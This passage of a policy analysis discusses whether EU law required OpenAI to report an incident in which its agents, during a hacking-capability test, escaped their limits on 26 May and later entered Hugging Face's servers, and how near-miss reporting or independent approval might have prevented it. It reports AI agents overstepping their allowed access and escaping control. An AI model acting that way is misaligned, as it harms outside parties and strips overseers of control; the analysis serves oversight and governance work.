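People disagree about whether European law required OpenAI to report the breach. The EU AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Copied code and data do not fit neatly into any of these categories. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the duty applied. Bastians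 and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but warn that it may not apply to future incidents. The attack also ended almost three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

A company that reports incidents only when it chooses to still decides what regulators know. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the breach. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it filed no formal report on a later discovery known as the RubyGems incident, and the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident has to be to require one.

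Rules that required a model to pass tests before further training might have prevented the attack, but only if the tests also measured whether the model stayed within its limits. OpenAI's model was already in a test of how well it could hack, and by late May OpenAI had evidence that some of its agents did not stay within their limits. Limits on autonomy might also have prevented the attack if someone independent had needed to approve restarting the tests on 7 July and had seen the earlier alerts.

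Reporting deadlines would have made little difference after the attack, because OpenAI told the public the day after it confirmed its role. They could have mattered much more before the attack if they had covered near misses. A report within 15 days of the escape on 26 May would have reached officials by 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. After the alert on 27 June, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, but a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside. None of the laws clearly required a report after the escape or the alert, because nobody outside OpenAI had yet been seriously harmed.
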